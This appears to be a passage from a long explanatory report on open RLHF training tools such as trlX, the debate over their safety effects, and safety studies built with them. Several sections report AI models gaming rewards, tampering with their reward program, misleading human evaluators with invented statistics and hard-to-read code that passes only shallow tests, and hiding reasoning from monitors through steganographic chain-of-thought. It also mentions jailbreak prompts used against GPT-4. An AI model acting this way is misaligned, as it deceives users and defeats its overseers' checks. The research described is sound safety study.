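Less is known about the others. Lile's Hugging Face profile still listed him as a member of SynthLabs in mid-2026, but people often leave old memberships up, so the listing doesn't show that the company is active. He had also recently published a dataset there under a different organisation's name. DeSouza is not an author of any of the five papers, and his current connection with the company, if he has one, is unknown. Biderman is an author of only the first. Lile said in late 2024 that Synth Labs still worked closely with EleutherAI, but its co-authors on the later papers came mostly from Stanford. No public statement by Synth Labs from 2026 has turned up, so it may still be operating quietly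 or may have stopped.

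## Why did people expect open RLHF tools to help or harm safety?

CarperAI presented RLHF as a way to make language models safer, and open release as a way to let more people study and use it. Some people who worried about AI risk thought that RLHF mainly made language models easier to sell, and that a free library would therefore speed up the arrival of dangerous systems. Others thought the technique was too superficial for its wider use to count as progress on safety.

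### The case for release

In its October 2022 announcement, CarperAI called RLHF "an essential step in making LLMs useful and safe". It complained that companies either kept their instruction-following models behind commercial interfaces or did not release them. Outsiders could send questions to InstructGPT but couldn't change its reward model or KL penalty to see what happened, so only OpenAI could trace the causes of any hidden faults in the training.

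With open weights and a training library, safety researchers can try to make the model they need, and nobody can change it halfway through the study. Castricato told Interconnects that some of his safety research at EleutherAI relied on prompts that got GPT-4, a closed model, to ignore its restrictions. Whenever he found a better prompt, he had to redo his results, and he had about a week before OpenAI blocked it. Lambert's team needed a model that never refused a request to build a safety dataset, but the closest public model they could find still refused 10 to 20% of the time.

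EleutherAI wanted to open up the research process too. Phang and colleagues called this "science in the open" in their 2022 paper on the collective, meaning that anyone could watch a project and contribute while it was under way. An outsider could then object to a bad dataset before anyone trained a model on it. Publishing finished models also allows correction, though later. Because CarperAI had put one of its dialogue models online, Rafailov and colleagues could test it, and they found it was no better than an untuned Pythia.

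The case for release also concerns whose values a model learns. Castricato remembered discussing Anthropic's public preference data with an EleutherAI member, probably from South Africa. Much of the data would have identified a writer as American, but none of it would have identified one as South African. Castricato blamed prompts written by well-meaning people in San Francisco, though this is a guess, since Anthropic's crowdworkers held the conversations. Outsiders could notice the slant only because Anthropic had released the data. A friend of Castricato's working on RLHF for Korean found that any comparable research in Korea stayed inside companies such as Naver and Samsung.

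To show what open tools might change, Lambert gave the example of Anthropic's "constitution", a written list of principles it uses to train its models. Customers who dislike one principle can't remove it, but developers with their own training pipeline can. Lambert also admitted that the people with time to label data for open projects are not a cross-section of the world, which was true of OpenAssistant's volunteers. Open tools let more groups decide what a model should value, but most still need money, data and engineers to do so.

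### The case that RLHF speeds up AI

CarperAI also predicted that its model would lead to "many new applications and companies". People who feared rapid progress in AI saw this as a reason for concern.

Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*, argues that AI would still have been a minor news story if ChatGPT had behaved like Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that began posting racist messages within a day of its release in 2016. He compares alignment techniques to the systems that control when a nuclear bomb explodes. Nobody would build bombs that went off at random, so the controls are part of what makes the weapon possible. Similarly, well-behaved models attract customers, investors and governments, whose money pays for more powerful models. Nielsen calls this a dilemma and doesn't conclude that people should stop alignment work, because humanity may also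 need it to build safe systems.

An open library could make the problem worse by helping useful models spread faster than people's understanding of them. OpenAI's RLHF code was private and improved only its own products, but any company with enough GPUs could use trlX to turn a raw model into a pleasant assistant without finding out why the model behaves as it does.

Paul Christiano, who helped develop RLHF at OpenAI and later led the work there on applying it to language models, defended the original research against the same charge in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023), published two months after ChatGPT came out. Before 2017, most machine-learning researchers he talked to thought that training AI on expensive human judgments was impractical. He wanted to show that it worked and then move on to harder methods, such as having AI systems debate each other so that people can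 judge answers they couldn't check alone. Many of these methods also need a reward learned from expensive judgments, and he thought researchers would learn more by building the simple version than by arguing about how it might fail.

Christiano doubted that RLHF had sped up AI very much, because safety researchers were a small part of the field and training on good examples worked nearly as well as RLHF for commercial purposes. He compared holding back RLHF to opposing improvements to the tax code so that people would resent taxes more. He also warned that a delay could backfire, because people would underestimate models that stayed awkward to use, and progress would be more abrupt once someone made them useful. He argued that heavy spending on AI today leaves less room for a sudden jump later. One commenter replied that it would be better still if everyone agreed not to rush.

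Christiano's main point arguably supports releasing software too, although he was defending research at one company and made no claim about release. If people have to build the basic method before they can work on its flaws, researchers outside OpenAI and Anthropic need some way to build it.

### Days or months?

In a footnote he added later, Christiano guessed "wildly" that his work on RLHF and early language models had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent between 2017 and 2020, and thought this might have brought powerful AI a few days closer. The two guesses are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is about four days.

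A commenter on the essay thought the effect was much larger. They estimated that ChatGPT had done as much for AI capabilities as $10 billion of extra investment, and that RLHF was responsible for most of its success. When Christiano called the figure unreasonable, the commenter explained it:

1. Total investment in AI in 2023 was perhaps $200–500 billion, including spending inside companies such as Google and Microsoft.
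2. The total could easily have differed by about half, or $100–250 billion.
3. About half of that variation, $50–125 billion, depended on whether particular products succeeded.
4. ChatGPT therefore needed to account for only 8 to 20% of the product-related variation to be worth $10 billion.

Christiano had objected that if every event of this size got so much credit, the combined effects would far exceed the actual variation in investment. He now conceded that this was partly wrong, because it is the variances that add up, rather than the effects themselves. If investment typically varies by $100 billion, a hundred independent causes could each shift it by $10 billion, since 100 × 10² = 100². He was probably happy to accept an increase of $10 billion, or 2 to 5% of the total. Another commenter thought the total was too high and that the big companies were together spending closer to $50 billion.

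The two still disagreed about what the money would do:

| Estimate by | Cause | Powerful AI arrives sooner by |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano | His own work at OpenAI, 2017–2020 | A few days |
| Christiano | The release of ChatGPT | 1–4 weeks |
| The commenter | The release of ChatGPT | 8–16 weeks |

The commenter's estimate was higher partly because they expected this money to go more directly into building general AI than most AI spending does. They also saw some chance that ChatGPT had greatly intensified the race between Google and Microsoft. They credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's impact, which would make RLHF's share at least 4–8 weeks. Nobody measured any of these effects, so the figures mainly show where the two disagreed. The estimates depend heavily on how important RLHF was to ChatGPT.

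Comparing two OpenAI models gave a rough test of PPO's effect. OpenAI had trained text-davinci-002 with supervised fine-tuning on highly rated outputs, and text-davinci-003 with PPO against a reward model. Christiano had seen comparisons in which text-davinci-003 was only modestly better. He attributed ChatGPT's impact to its conversational design, its easy access and the public's failure to notice earlier progress. A commenter who used OpenAI's models most days had also seen a bigger improvement from the original GPT-3 to text-davinci-002 than from text-davinci-002 to text-davinci-003. But another commenter had found conversations with text-davinci-002 unimpressive and thought ChatGPT was clearly better on the day it came out. Text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 may also have had different training data, so PPO wasn't necessarily the only difference between them.

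In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, became aggressive toward users. Christiano's critic took this as evidence that a chatbot without RLHF was not a viable product, relying on an outsider's guess that Microsoft hadn't used RLHF. Others thought Microsoft had trained Sydney badly, because it repeated itself in ways that earlier models without RLHF had not.

One commenter suggested that RLHF might improve good answers only modestly but do much more to prevent bad ones. This would explain why RLHF looked unimportant in ordinary comparisons but still mattered to a company deciding whether to launch a product. We can't test the idea with CarperAI's dialogue win rates, because its annotators ignored harmfulness.

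### Would others have built it anyway?

Christiano was sure someone would have developed RLHF eventually. He thought John Schulman, a co-inventor of PPO whose team probably built ChatGPT, would have done it or found something equally good. His critic replied that Schulman was also motivated by safety, and might not have worked on it if someone had persuaded him that RLHF removed a commercial bottleneck. The critic also pointed out that no capabilities-focused lab besides OpenAI had set up its own RLHF pipeline by then. Anthropic had one, but many of its staff came from OpenAI.

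Another commenter argued that Christiano's work made no difference if RLHF was inevitable, and did net harm if it wasn't. Christiano rejected both claims, saying that doing something sooner matters even if it would have happened anyway, and that any harm has to be compared with the benefits.

The same reasoning applies to trlX. CarperAI released it shortly before ChatGPT gave many companies a reason to want such software, and DeepSpeed-Chat and DPO followed in 2023. If trlX made large-scale open RLHF available six months early, it should get credit for the research and blame for the products that came six months sooner as a result, but not for everything people later did with preference training.

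Christiano found one argument against the value of his early work persuasive. Most of the follow-up work became practical only with models better than GPT-3, so researchers could have waited for someone else to develop RLHF. He had expected debate and similar methods to give interesting results with one of the smaller versions of GPT-3, and was wrong by a factor of about 100. The argument also applies to CarperAI, whose human evaluations stopped at 20 billion parameters, about a ninth of GPT-3's size. An open library in 2022 could help people study the ordinary faults of RLHF, such as over-optimisation, but it may have come too early for more ambitious safety methods.

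### Is RLHF too shallow to count as safety progress?

Casper and colleagues (2023) argue in *Open problems and fundamental limitations of RLHF* that better data or training could fix some of RLHF's problems, but that RLHF can't solve others alone. People can't reliably judge work that is too difficult for them to check, and a single reward model can't represent a society whose members disagree. They therefore want RLHF to be one of several safeguards. If they are right, giving more people access to RLHF would improve safety but would not prevent some of the worst accidents.

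A commenter on Christiano's essay illustrated how a repair can be too shallow. Alice trains an agent in an environment that contains the program calculating its reward, and the agent learns to tamper with the program. She adds a penalty whenever the agent gets into a position where it could easily tamper, and the tampering stops, so her repair would look like a complete success in ordinary tests. Bob objects that a more capable agent could pick up harmless-looking knowledge in many places and later combine it into a plan that her penalty doesn't cover.

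Critics also worried that RLHF "covers up problems" by training models to avoid behaviour that looks bad. Christiano agreed that some outputs look fine but aren't, but said researchers could still train models without RLHF, or have weak judges supervise a model and stronger judges check the results. He also thought that without RLHF, companies would use cruder fixes that hid the same problems. The experiment with weak judges requires training a model, so his answer also supports giving outsiders the tools.

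Another commenter thought that RLHF removed a useful safety property. In this view, a model trained only to predict text approximates what the real world would produce, and RLHF changes its predictions in ways nobody can trace. Christiano replied that most of the changes people complained about came from supervised fine-tuning, and that he couldn't see which safety property was lost. He asked for a detailed argument or direct evidence.

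The technical limits of RLHF don't settle whether spreading it is good or bad. *Compendium of problems with RLHF*, a forum post that lists such limits, explicitly leaves out the possible harm that RLHF research does to the world. A technique that is inadequate for future systems can still be worth opening up, since outsiders may find faults its inventors missed, but it can also give companies false confidence.

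Casper and colleagues want companies to disclose more about how they use RLHF, for instance to auditors. A researcher can use the trlX library to study how RLHF behaves on an open model, but not to find out how OpenAI chose its annotators or which responses its reward model learned to score highly. An auditor could examine these things without anyone releasing software to the public.

Open tools partly address the problem of disagreement. If one reward model can't represent everyone, different communities can train their own. But each community would still have to combine its members' views, and a group with harmful aims could use the same software.

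### Why tools are different from weights

Much of the argument about open AI concerns model weights, but trlX was training software. Someone who downloads a model's weights can use them immediately and often remove the developer's safeguards. *ASI existential risk* (Nielsen, 2025) cites the biologist Kevin Esvelt's finding that a few hundred dollars of fine-tuning made an open model far more helpful for producing pandemic agents. A training library contains no knowledge about pandemic agents, and it is useless without a capable model to train.

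*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) defines the marginal risk of a release as the harm it adds beyond what people could do without it. The paper estimates this for a particular threat by examining what attackers can already do and how well existing defences work. Suppose a fraudster in late 2022 wanted a model that writes convincing scam emails. They could already download GPT-J, find examples of such emails and run ordinary fine-tuning. With trlX they could also reward the model for emails that a second model scored as persuasive. The marginal risk is only the improvement from adding this reward, and PPO was so hard to run that many fraudsters would have done better to collect more examples.

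For this kind of misuse, the marginal risk of trlX was therefore probably small. Marginal risk is harder to apply to the worry that RLHF speeds up AI in general, because no attacker is involved and the effect is spread over thousands of ordinary business decisions. Alternatives to trlX also appeared quickly, so any effect it had, good or bad, was probably largest in its first few months.

Training tools and model weights also make each other more useful. StableVicuna needed both trlX and Meta's LLaMA. A library that looks harmless when the best open model has 20 billion parameters may have larger effects once much better weights are public. CarperAI couldn't control which models other developers would release, so it couldn't fully predict what its library would make possible.

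The same test applies to the benefits of trlX. If a safety researcher could have done a study with TRL or ordinary fine-tuning, trlX gets little credit for it.

### What evidence could settle the disagreement?

Some of this disagreement is about how fast AI should develop, and knowing who used trlX wouldn't settle that. Three other points are easier to check.

- **Who used the tools, and for what?** If most users were academics studying how reward models fail, the case for release is stronger. If most were companies building assistants, the tools mainly spread capabilities. Public papers will probably make the balance look better than it was, because researchers publish while companies often don't. The private RLHF work that Lambert attributed to Stability, for example, would not show up in such a count.
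- **What would have existed anyway?** This depends on when alternatives appeared and whether they could handle the same work. A project that needed PPO on a 20-billion-parameter model in early 2023 had few other options. A project that trained a small model to write positive film reviews could probably have managed with TRL.
- **Did the safety findings need open training?** Researchers can learn some things by questioning a commercial chatbot, and more by examining downloaded weights. Other findings require them to train a model several times and change one thing each time. Castricato's experiments with incomplete preference datasets were of this kind. If the most important safety findings came from studies of finished models, companies could have made them possible by releasing weights or giving researchers better access, and an open training library deserves less of the credit.

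## What safety research has used open preference training?

Safety researchers trained models with trlX, and at least two of their studies would have been very hard to do with finished models alone. In 2023, a team led from Cambridge used the library to reproduce an OpenAI result on reward over-optimisation and test a remedy. In 2024, another team found that people got worse at spotting a model's mistakes after the model went through RLHF. These results are now fairly old, and the models the two teams trained had at most 7 billion parameters. Two studies from 2025 and 2026 used TRL and verl instead.

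### Papers that trained with trlX

Nobody has published a count of the papers that used trlX. A web search for safety papers that used it found four. These are a sample, and because the search covered only safety papers, they don't show what share of trlX users did safety research.

One of the four, *More RLHF, More Trust?* (2024), examines how preference training affects a model's trustworthiness. The team used trlX on four A100 GPUs to train three sizes of Pythia and a 7-billion-parameter Llama with SFT, PPO and DPO. CarperAI lists only PPO and ILQL among the library's methods, so the team presumably added DPO itself. The team could have used published models only if someone had already trained matching versions with each method from the same starting point.

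The study's learning rates make it hard to compare model sizes. For PPO, the rate was 0.000002 for the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia but a hundred times lower for the two larger models. The larger models had the same low rate for DPO, a twenty-fifth of Zephyr's. Training may have changed these models very little, so any difference in behavior from the smaller ones could be due to the learning rate as well as size.

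*Tiny Refinements Elicit Resilience* (2024) uses trlX to train two models at once. One attacks a target model with provocative prompts, and the other, called a sentinel, defends it. Each has its own reward, so the team built a two-agent version of the library, with new functions for generating text, processing rewards and updating weights. The two models learn separately in one variant and share a value function in another. An experiment like this needs training code that researchers can modify, which a company's interface doesn't provide.

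The other two studies are *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) and *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023). Neither lists the trlX paper in its references, so a count of that paper's citations would miss both. Wen and colleagues link to the trlX library in a footnote. The documentation for Coste and colleagues' code, *llm_optimization*, credits trlX and OpenAssistant.

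Searching for the library's name can also turn up papers that did not use it. *InstructPatentGPT* (2024), which applies RLHF to patent writing, mentions trlX only as one of three alternatives to TRL. Its author had to train on a single GPU with 16 GB of memory, and used TRL, LoRA and 8-bit weights. The paper that introduced DPO is the best-known general methods paper to build on CarperAI's models.

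### Over-optimisation with public models

Over-optimisation is expensive to study with people, because they would have to rate new outputs throughout training. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), OpenAI's Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a large "gold" reward model instead. The gold model picked the better answer in each pair, and the team trained much smaller proxy reward models on these choices. When they optimised a language model against a proxy, the gold score rose at first but fell once optimisation had gone far enough. Larger proxies and more data reduced the problem but did not remove it.

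Their models were private, so outsiders couldn't rerun the experiment. Coste and colleagues rebuilt it from public parts:

| | Gao, Schulman and Hilton | Coste and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | Private, based on GPT | Pythia, 1.4B |
| Proxy reward models | Private, based on GPT | Based on Pythia, 7M, 44M and 1.3B |
| Gold reward model | Private, 6.9B | Public, 7B, trained on human preferences |
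| Wrong labels in the proxy's training data | None | None or 25% |

The wrong labels stand in for the disagreements between human labelers.

The team optimised in two ways. One was PPO. The other, best-of-n sampling, leaves the language model unchanged: it writes n answers and the proxy picks its favourite. The KL divergence of the chosen answers from the model's ordinary output then has a simple formula:

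```
KL = log n − (n − 1) / n
```

The divergence is 1.8 with 16 answers and 8.4 with 12,500, the most the team tried. Each further point of divergence needs nearly three times as many answers. Generating and scoring 12,500 answers to each of 1,000 prompts took about 700 GPU-hours, and the team published the scored answers so that others wouldn't have to repeat the work.

Coste and colleagues found the same pattern as OpenAI, though they didn't match its exact curves. Under PPO, over-optimisation grew as training continued. With best-of-n it was hard to see unless a quarter of the labels were wrong, probably because choosing the best of even 12,500 answers is fairly weak optimisation. Some of the text was obviously worse. When asked for the airport nearest to Seattle, a model trained against one proxy named the right airport and then repeatedly called it a major hub. The proxy seems to have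 rewarded long answers regardless of their content.

The remedy was to train five reward models on the same data with different random seeds and combine their scores. The team tried the plain average and two more cautious rules:

```
worst case:            R = min( R_1, ..., R_5 )
uncertainty-weighted:  R = mean( R_i ) − λ · variance( R_i )
```

Suppose four reward models give an answer 2 points and the fifth, which has some flaw, gives it 7. Another answer gets 2.8 from all five. The first answer has the higher average, 3 to 2.8, so the language model can still exploit the flaw. The worst-case rule gives the first answer its lowest score, 2. The weighted rule, with λ at 0.1, subtracts 0.1 times the variance of 4 from the average, which gives 2.6. The second answer scores 2.8 under both rules because the reward models agree on it, so it ranks higher.

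For best-of-n, the ensembles raised the final gold score by about 30% over a single reward model, and by about 75% when a quarter of the labels were wrong. For PPO, the cautious rules reduced over-optimisation, and adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 eliminated it. With a single reward model, the coefficient had to be 0.2, which clearly lowered the final score. CarperAI had relied on stopping its runs early, while Coste and colleagues could continue for 10,000 steps with the cautious rules and see no decline. However, the gold model only imitates human judgment, so the language model could have exploited its faults without anyone noticing.

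A second open project, *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024), found the same rise and fall in the gold score using Meta's OPT models, with a 1.3-billion-parameter proxy and a 6.7-billion-parameter gold model. It reduced the remedy's computing requirements by giving one reward model three output layers instead of training three whole models. At two bytes per parameter, the shared model needs about 2.6 GB instead of 7.8 GB, and it performed about as well.

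OpenAI discovered this pattern first, so the open studies deserve credit mainly for confirming it and for testing a fix that others could check. The best-of-n experiments didn't need reinforcement learning, and researchers could have run them by downloading a language model and training the reward models with ordinary fine-tuning software. They needed a PPO library to test whether the fix also worked when the language model itself was being trained. A commercial interface would not have helped with either kind of experiment.

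Coste's five proxy reward models differed slightly in their loss on held-out comparisons, but the one with the highest loss did not suffer from over-optimisation, while others with lower losses did. With only five models and small differences in loss, this is a hint that good accuracy may not predict how a reward model holds up under optimisation. RewardBench, the test used for Synth Labs' reasoning judges, also uses comparisons, measuring how often a reward model picks the better of two existing answers. Researchers can run such a test on downloaded weights in much less time than a PPO run takes, and it can expose serious weaknesses, but they can only check how a reward model holds up under optimisation by optimising against it.

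### Models that mislead their evaluators

In the Seattle example, anyone could see that the answer had gone wrong. Wen and colleagues studied whether RLHF can also produce wrong answers that people accept. They distinguish between whether an answer is correct, whether a person with limited time thinks it is correct, and how much reward it receives in training. If the reward fails to penalize the errors that people miss, a model that learns to exploit the reward may fool people too.

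The team tested this on two tasks. In the first, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. The team trained it with PPO against two reward models, one trained on human judgments of similar arguments and the other on general preferences collected on Chatbot Arena. In the second task, a 7-billion-parameter Deepseek-Coder model wrote programs. There weren't enough human judgments to train a reward model for this task, so the team rewarded the model when its program passed the two easiest of the problem's tests, of which there were 34 on average. The team chose this rule after seeing that people checking programs usually wrote only two or three simple tests.

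The team then hired 35 people to judge the arguments and 10 computer science and engineering students to judge the programs. They had three minutes for an argument and ten for a program, earned more for correct verdicts, and didn't know whether the model had gone through RLHF. The results, in percent, are:

| | Arguments, task-specific reward | Arguments, general reward | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
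| Rise in human approval (points) | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| Wrong verdicts, before → after RLHF | 42.9 → 58.5 | 40.8 → 48.2 | 31.3 → 45.7 |
| Incorrect outputs accepted, before → after | 41.0 → 65.1 | 46.7 → 70.2 | 29.6 → 47.9 |

Approval rose in all three cases, but the models' accuracy barely improved. With the task-specific reward, people did worse than random guessing between the two answers. The team calculated the last row only from questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF, so an increase in difficult questions can't explain that row's results.

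The evaluators spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF and wrote slightly more tests for them, so carelessness alone doesn't explain their errors. Between 71% and 90% of evaluators made more errors than before, which means the effect wasn't limited to a few gullible people.

The most useful check repeated the training with correctness itself as the reward. The model became more accurate, and its wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that the problem came from the flawed reward rather than from PPO.

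The trained models misled people in different ways on the two tasks. In their arguments, they invented more convincing evidence and stopped contradicting themselves. One made up statistics to support a wrong answer about open-access journals, and an evaluator wrote that the statistics showed the answer was correct. The programs became harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more complicated control flow, so evaluators relied more on running tests. One program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the problem's own tests. The earlier program for the same problem had passed 58.3% of them and failed the evaluator's first test.

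Existing detection methods did not catch this behaviour. Researchers had built a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity, and used it to identify almost all the bad code from a model deliberately trained to write it. Wen and colleagues improved the probe and tried it on their programming model, where it did little better than guessing.

The programming result is the less convincing of the two. A reward that ignores most of a problem's tests invites this failure, and the reward came from a program, so it wasn't really human feedback. Wen and colleagues can reply that their rule matched people's verdicts almost as well as people matched each other's, with a correlation of 0.59 against 0.63. The general reward for arguments is better evidence because it came from a widely used source of preferences, but the evaluators had a very hard task. They had three minutes, and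 5,000 tokens of text take about a quarter of an hour to read at an ordinary speed, so they had to rely heavily on the argument. With more time they might have caught many of the errors.

This study also gives a reason to be careful with human win rates, including CarperAI's and the laboratories'. People are probably reliable judges of whether a summary covers a Reddit post, but they may be much less reliable when an answer contains a claim they can't quickly check.

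Wen and colleagues needed to train their own models because weights published before and after RLHF would have allowed the human comparison, but not the experiment with a different reward, which identifies the cause. Three of the study's nine authors worked at Anthropic, so it wasn't independent of the frontier laboratories, but the team ran its published experiments on public models with CarperAI's library. According to the paper, earlier research on misleading models had mostly induced the behaviour on purpose, for instance by telling a model to deceive.

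### Less variety, better generalisation

RLHF can also make a model's answers more alike. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2024) separated the effects of SFT, reward modelling and reinforcement learning in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*. RLHF generalised better than SFT to prompts unlike those in training, but it produced less varied answers. Both findings are relevant to safety, because a model should keep behaving well when users ask unexpected things, and a model that millions of people consult shouldn't give all of them the same opinion.

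The formula that DPO starts from, which gives the best policy under a KL penalty, helps explain the loss of variety. Suppose a model is equally likely to tell either of two jokes, and the reward model scores one of them half a point higher. With β at 0.5, the best policy tells the preferred joke 73% of the time. With β at 0.05, it does so 99.995% of the time. Training normally stops well before the policy reaches that optimum, but a slight preference can still make a good alternative rare.

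*Attributing Model Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, a study on EleutherAI's site, mentions the common complaint that ChatGPT knows only a handful of jokes. It distinguishes variety in a model's next-token predictions from variety in its finished texts, and finds that supervised fine-tuning and reward-based training affect the two differently. The team trained a series of models under controlled conditions and compared them with models released by others.

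Anthropic had already noticed part of this, but outside researchers worked out which stage of training caused it. The survey *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) cites Bai and colleagues at Anthropic for the observation that RLHF leaves a model's output with low entropy, meaning that the model concentrates its probability on a few answers. The survey adds that a pretrained model's probabilities often match how frequently it is right, but RLHF can spoil this match.

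Researchers can now study some of these questions without training a model, because anyone can download Ai2's models from successive stages and measure how variety changes from one to the next. They still have to train models if they want to change a single setting, such as β, and keep everything else the same. The loss of variety has also persisted in methods developed after RLHF. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) examines it in models trained with verifiable rewards.

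### Cheaper experiments in 2025 and 2026

Newer libraries have made some of these experiments cheap to run. *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision* (2025) studies models that learn to disguise their written reasoning when training penalises parts of it. This is another way to satisfy the training signal without doing what the developer wanted, and it matters because developers read this reasoning to look for bad intentions.

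The team chose TRL because its PPO trainer was flexible and had good community support, but they still had to rewrite the central training step to save memory and penalise individual tokens. Each run took between 2 and 14.5 hours on one rented A100 and cost $3.28 to $23.78, plus up to about $10 for evaluation. Paying people now costs more than training in this kind of research. Wen and colleagues paid up to $9 for one verdict on a program, so three confident, correct verdicts cost more than the longest run.

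*Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) examines a different safety problem: whether further training might undo a behaviour change made by editing a model's weights. The researchers started with downloaded weights, but had to train the model further themselves because they were studying the effects of that training. They ran both SFT and PPO, using a modified version of verl for PPO. The paper's subtitle, "Behavioural Recovery Without Weight-Edit Reversal", describes a model whose old behaviour returns even though the edit is still in its weights.

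Most of the components for the PPO stage already existed. The prompts came from Anthropic's 2022 preference data, and the reward model was a downloadable 8-billion-parameter model from the Skywork series. Each run made about 420 updates of 256 samples each. That is about 108,000 replies, less than a tenth of the number CarperAI used for dialogue. The KL coefficient was 0.001, the same as Anthropic's in 2022.

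### Do small models say anything about frontier systems?

These findings may reveal little about the systems people worry about most, which are much larger than the models studied. Coste's main experiments used a reward model with 44 million parameters, and Wen's models had 7 billion. The effects of RLHF can differ with size. In Anthropic's experiments, it lowered the test scores of small models but not large ones. *RLHF Deciphered* notes that nobody had comprehensively compared how the effects of RLHF and SFT change with size.

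The objection is weakest for over-optimisation. Private models based on GPT and public models from two other families all showed the same rise and fall, and OpenAI found that larger reward models delayed the problem without preventing it. Coste's remedy also worked with larger reward models. With a quarter of the labels wrong, the gold model preferred PPO with the uncertainty-weighted rule to PPO with a single reward model in 59% of comparisons when the reward models had 7 million parameters, and in 63% when they had 1.3 billion. These results don't suggest that the benefit disappears with scale, but its size is unknown for frontier reward models, which are far larger.

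Wen's result is harder to extend to stronger models. It arises partly because people get tired and trust confident arguments, whichever model wrote them. A stronger model would make fewer mistakes on these tasks, so it would have fewer chances to mislead people. But its remaining mistakes might be more persuasive, and people would use it for harder questions that they are less able to check. The team tested only fairly skilled evaluators with short time limits, and says that people with more or less ability might respond differently. The experiment is good evidence that ordinary RLHF can teach a model to mislead people, but its percentages shouldn't be applied to current chatbots.

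The size of public models is less of an obstacle than it was in 2023, because developers have since released weights for models with hundreds of billions of parameters. Most academic budgets still can't cover running PPO on one of them many times with different rewards, but AI companies could do this more easily. Wen and colleagues have published their code, so a company could repeat the comparison on its own models before and after RLHF without giving outsiders access to either version.

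## What capabilities did open preference training spread?

Open preference training mainly spread the ability to turn a raw language model into a pleasant assistant. In 2023 it did little to improve a model's knowledge or problem-solving. Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers later improved harder skills, but the companies behind the strongest open-weight models mostly used their own code for it. Open preference training tools also let anyone with a model's weights change which requests it refuses.

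### What RLHF added to imitation

By the time StableVicuna came out, other groups had built open assistants without reinforcement learning. In his lecture, Lambert dates Alpaca to 13 March 2023 and Vicuna to 30 March. Both were versions of LLaMA fine-tuned on text from OpenAI's models. The Vicuna team claimed that its model reached 90% of ChatGPT's quality.

In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested such claims by fine-tuning GPT-2 and two sizes of LLaMA on up to 150 million tokens of mostly ChatGPT output. About 70 crowdworkers compared these models' answers to 255 prompts with ChatGPT's, without knowing which was which. They rated around 70% of the best imitation model's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

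The answers were much less impressive when someone checked the facts. The team asked one imitation model how actor-critic methods, the family that includes PPO, improve on an older algorithm called REINFORCE. Its answer had an overview, a list of differences and a closing summary, as ChatGPT's did, but nearly everything in it was wrong. One false claim was that REINFORCE uses a separate critic for each action, when the standard version has no critic.

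Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, showed the same weakness. The scores are percentages of correct answers:

| Model | No imitation data | Broad ChatGPT conversations | Questions like those in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 17 | 10 | 22 |
| LLaMA 13B | 20 | 15 | 27 |
| ChatGPT | 31 | | |

Broad imitation made both models less accurate but more certain in tone. GPT-4 rated 57% of the original LLaMA's answers as authoritative in tone, compared with 98% after the most imitation training. The last column shows results from training on about 6,000 questions and answers that ChatGPT wrote in the style of the test. This training closed 7 points of the larger model's 11-point gap with ChatGPT.

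Gudibande and colleagues concluded that open developers should work on better base models instead of imitating closed ones. This describes early 2023 well, but their result for targeted data has probably held up better than the claim in the paper's title. Later recipes such as Tülu 3 also relied heavily on model-written examples, though they aimed them at particular skills and started from much stronger base models.

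Castricato saw at Stability how much style could affect a score. He told Interconnects that his team once put a phrase about being an AI agent trained by OpenAI in front of the text before evaluating StableLM, Stability's language model, and the scores improved.

None of the imitation models in this experiment had gone through RLHF, so it can't show what RLHF would have added. Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AlpacaFarm*, measured that directly. They fine-tuned LLaMA 7B on 10,000 examples, paid crowdworkers about $3,000 to compare pairs of its answers, and trained it further with several methods. People then compared each version with text-davinci-003 on 805 instructions:

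| Version of LLaMA 7B | Win rate against text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|
| Base model | 6.5% |
| SFT on 10,000 examples | 44.3% |
| SFT on 52,000 examples | 40.7% |
| SFT, then the best of 1,024 answers | 50.7% |
| SFT, then PPO | 55.1% |

SFT accounts for 38 of the 49 points between the base model and the PPO model, and PPO added the other 11. Using more than five times as many examples for SFT didn't improve its result. By the odds calculation used earlier for CarperAI's summaries, the PPO model would beat the SFT model about 61% of the time, which is close to what CarperAI reported for dialogue.

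Much of the gain may have come from longer answers. When asked for the five most common causes of stress, the SFT model listed work, money, relationships, health and family in one sentence. After PPO, the model gave a numbered list and explained each cause. The average answer grew from 278 characters to 637 (the paper gives the second figure in tokens, but answers were capped at 300 tokens), and Dubois and colleagues found that their crowdworkers preferred longer answers. That preference isn't necessarily a mistake, since some users would find the longer answer more helpful, but it is weak evidence that the model had learned anything new about stress.

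The crowdworkers preferred the PPO model to ChatGPT, which won 52.9% of its comparisons with text-davinci-003, but the team had asked ChatGPT to keep its answers short. Without that limit, ChatGPT won 89% of the time in a similar automatic test, while the PPO model won 44%.

RLHF made open models somewhat more pleasant to use in 2023, but SFT improved them much more. RLHF didn't depend on trlX, since *AlpacaFarm* came with its own PPO code. Most of *AlpacaFarm*'s methods took less than two hours to train on one machine with eight GPUs, and DPO did exactly as well as PPO in its simulated tests.

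### Did companies adopt trlX?

CarperAI wanted companies to use its library, trlX, which Castricato called a "one stop shop for enterprises" in the Interconnects interview. CarperAI packaged trlX on top of the software images that Megatron-DeepSpeed users already had, so an engineering team could install it on an existing cluster with little extra work. Few hobbyists could have used CarperAI's trainers for models above 20 billion parameters.

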